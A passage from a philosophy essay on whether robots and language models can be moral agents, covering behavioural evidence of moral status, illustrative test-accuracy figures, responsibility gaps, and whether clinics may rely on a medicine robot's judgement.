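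Gudmunsen discusses an argument that moral agency does not require consciousness. According to this argument, people are competent at recognising moral agents without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. He objects that we may well know that other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. For example, people recognised gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of protons, but nothing is gold unless its atoms have 79 of them.

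Gudmunsen tries to repair the argument by applying it only to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to know about. This deals with the first weakness, but the gold example still counts against the repaired version. At most, the argument shows that we can ascribe agency without first checking for consciousness.

#### Status and agency

John Danaher defends a related view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). It holds that if a robot performs in roughly the same way as beings that have moral status, we should accept that the robot has moral status too. His argument concerns what we owe to robots rather than the sceptic's question of whether robots can be responsible for what they do.

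The evidential part of Danaher's argument also applies fairly well to moral agency. If behaviour is the best evidence we have of whether another being can suffer, it may also be the best evidence we have of whether that being can act for moral reasons.

But a defender of ethical behaviourism can also appeal to caution, which favours different mistakes about moral status and moral agency. If we wrongly believe that a robot can suffer, we may waste some kindness on it, but the opposite mistake could lead us to treat it cruelly, so we have reason to accept fairly weak evidence of moral status. If we wrongly believe that a robot is responsible for a death, the people who built and used it may escape blame. This is Véliz's main worry about attributing agency to algorithms, because it would reward companies for being reckless. So even if a robot's behaviour is enough reason to treat it gently,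 we should require more before we hold it responsible.

### Proof and evidence

If "establish" means "prove", a sceptic need only show that something could behave like a moral agent without being one. But we rarely demand proof of this kind. A positive pregnancy test is good evidence that a woman is pregnant, although the test is sometimes wrong. The strength of behavioural evidence depends on how often things without moral agency would pass the test, and we can't infer that from the mere possibility of one passing.

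Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 machines have M, so that a machine picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of having it. All of them take a behavioural test, and 95 per cent of the machines with M pass. The value of a pass then depends on the other 900. (All these figures are made up for illustration.)

| | 5% of machines without M pass | 90% of machines without M pass |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with M that pass | 95 | 95 |
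| Machines without M that pass | 45 | 810 |
| Chance that a machine that passes has M | 95 out of 140, or 68% | 95 out of 905, or 10.5% |

A pass in the first column is strong evidence, though well short of proof. In the second column, a pass is almost worthless as evidence, even though machines with M pass just as often as in the first.

Training on human text can move a test from the first column towards the second. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Descartes's view that the only reliable outward sign of thought is the appropriate use of language in endlessly varied circumstances. This view was reasonable for centuries, because no machine could use language that way. Language models have now learnt from many human apologies, confessions and arguments about right and wrong, so we would expect one to write a moving apology whether or not it has M.

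Running more tests of the same kind is of limited help. At the rates in the second column, a machine would need to pass about 55 independent tests to reach the 68 per cent that one pass gives at the rates in the first. But the tests would not be independent. If training on human text explains why a model without M passes one of them, the same training will probably enable it to pass the others.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who agrees with Johnson might think that at most one machine in a hundred has M. A pass on the better test would then raise the probability to no more than 16 per cent. With the nurse, we start out nearly certain because we know a great deal about human adults, and we would remain so even if the test were poor. So it is misleading to say that we judge other people by their behaviour alone. Her behaviour mainly shows whether she is an exception,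 such as someone whose psychotic illness prevents her from understanding what she is doing.

How good a test can be also depends on which property M is. If M is acting for the right reasons, most lookalikes should fail some of the adversarial tests that Haas and colleagues propose. If M is sentience, it is much harder to think of anything that a model could not have learnt to say from sentient people. Researchers could train a model on text that never mentions guilt and see whether it still described something like guilt after causing harm. Such a description would be much better evidence than an ordinary apology, but guilt comes up, at least indirectly, in so much of what people write that it would be difficult to remove every trace of it.

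### Whom to blame

The dead patient's family will want to know who is to blame for the late e-mail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Andreas Matthias's idea of a "responsibility gap", which grows as computers become more complex and people have less control over them. The gap seems widest if the robot acted unpredictably and is not a moral agent.

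Johnson would deny that there is a gap here. She discusses a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody was operating it, and neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But the designers made it to explode under any sufficient weight, and the soldiers put it in the field. She says the same about a program that breaks into computers across the internet and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but that only means they are taking a risk when they release it.

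This seems right about the medicine robot, and it holds whether or not the robot has M. The manufacturer and the clinic must answer for how they built and used the robot even if it is a moral agent, just as a hospital must answer for leaving an incompetent nurse in charge of a ward. If the robot is a moral agent, the family could blame it too, but that would not excuse anyone else.

If the manufacturer and the clinic both took every reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame. That is hard for the family to accept, but it also happens without a machine, as when a patient dies of an allergy that nobody could have known about.

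The family might still want to say that what the robot did was wrong. Semler's thesis allows this by distinguishing agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. She argued in January 2025 that the AI systems of the time were neither, because they lacked mental states and responded only minimally to moral reasons. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so her judgement of their abilities may need revising.

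### Relying on a machine's judgement

A clinic can rely on a robot to judge when to accept a refusal without first deciding whether the robot is a moral agent, just as it can rely on a thermometer that does not understand fever. The clinic needs good evidence that the robot's judgements are acceptable in the kinds of cases it will meet, and people who will check the robot's work and answer for its mistakes.

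Semler disagrees, arguing that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. A good nurse accepts a refusal out of respect for the patient, but on Semler's view no one acts when the robot accepts it.

This objection is strong for some decisions. A woman who is refused an organ transplant may reasonably want a person to have considered her case and to be able to justify the decision to her. She could object to a machine deciding even if it were right more often than the doctors. A patient seems to lose nothing important when a robot decides whether to remind her about a pill at noon or at one. The people who gave the robot that job also made a moral decision, which they can explain to her.

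Learning that the robot is a moral agent would not be enough for the clinic either, because a nurse who ignores a patient out of spite is also a moral agent, and the clinic should not rely on her.
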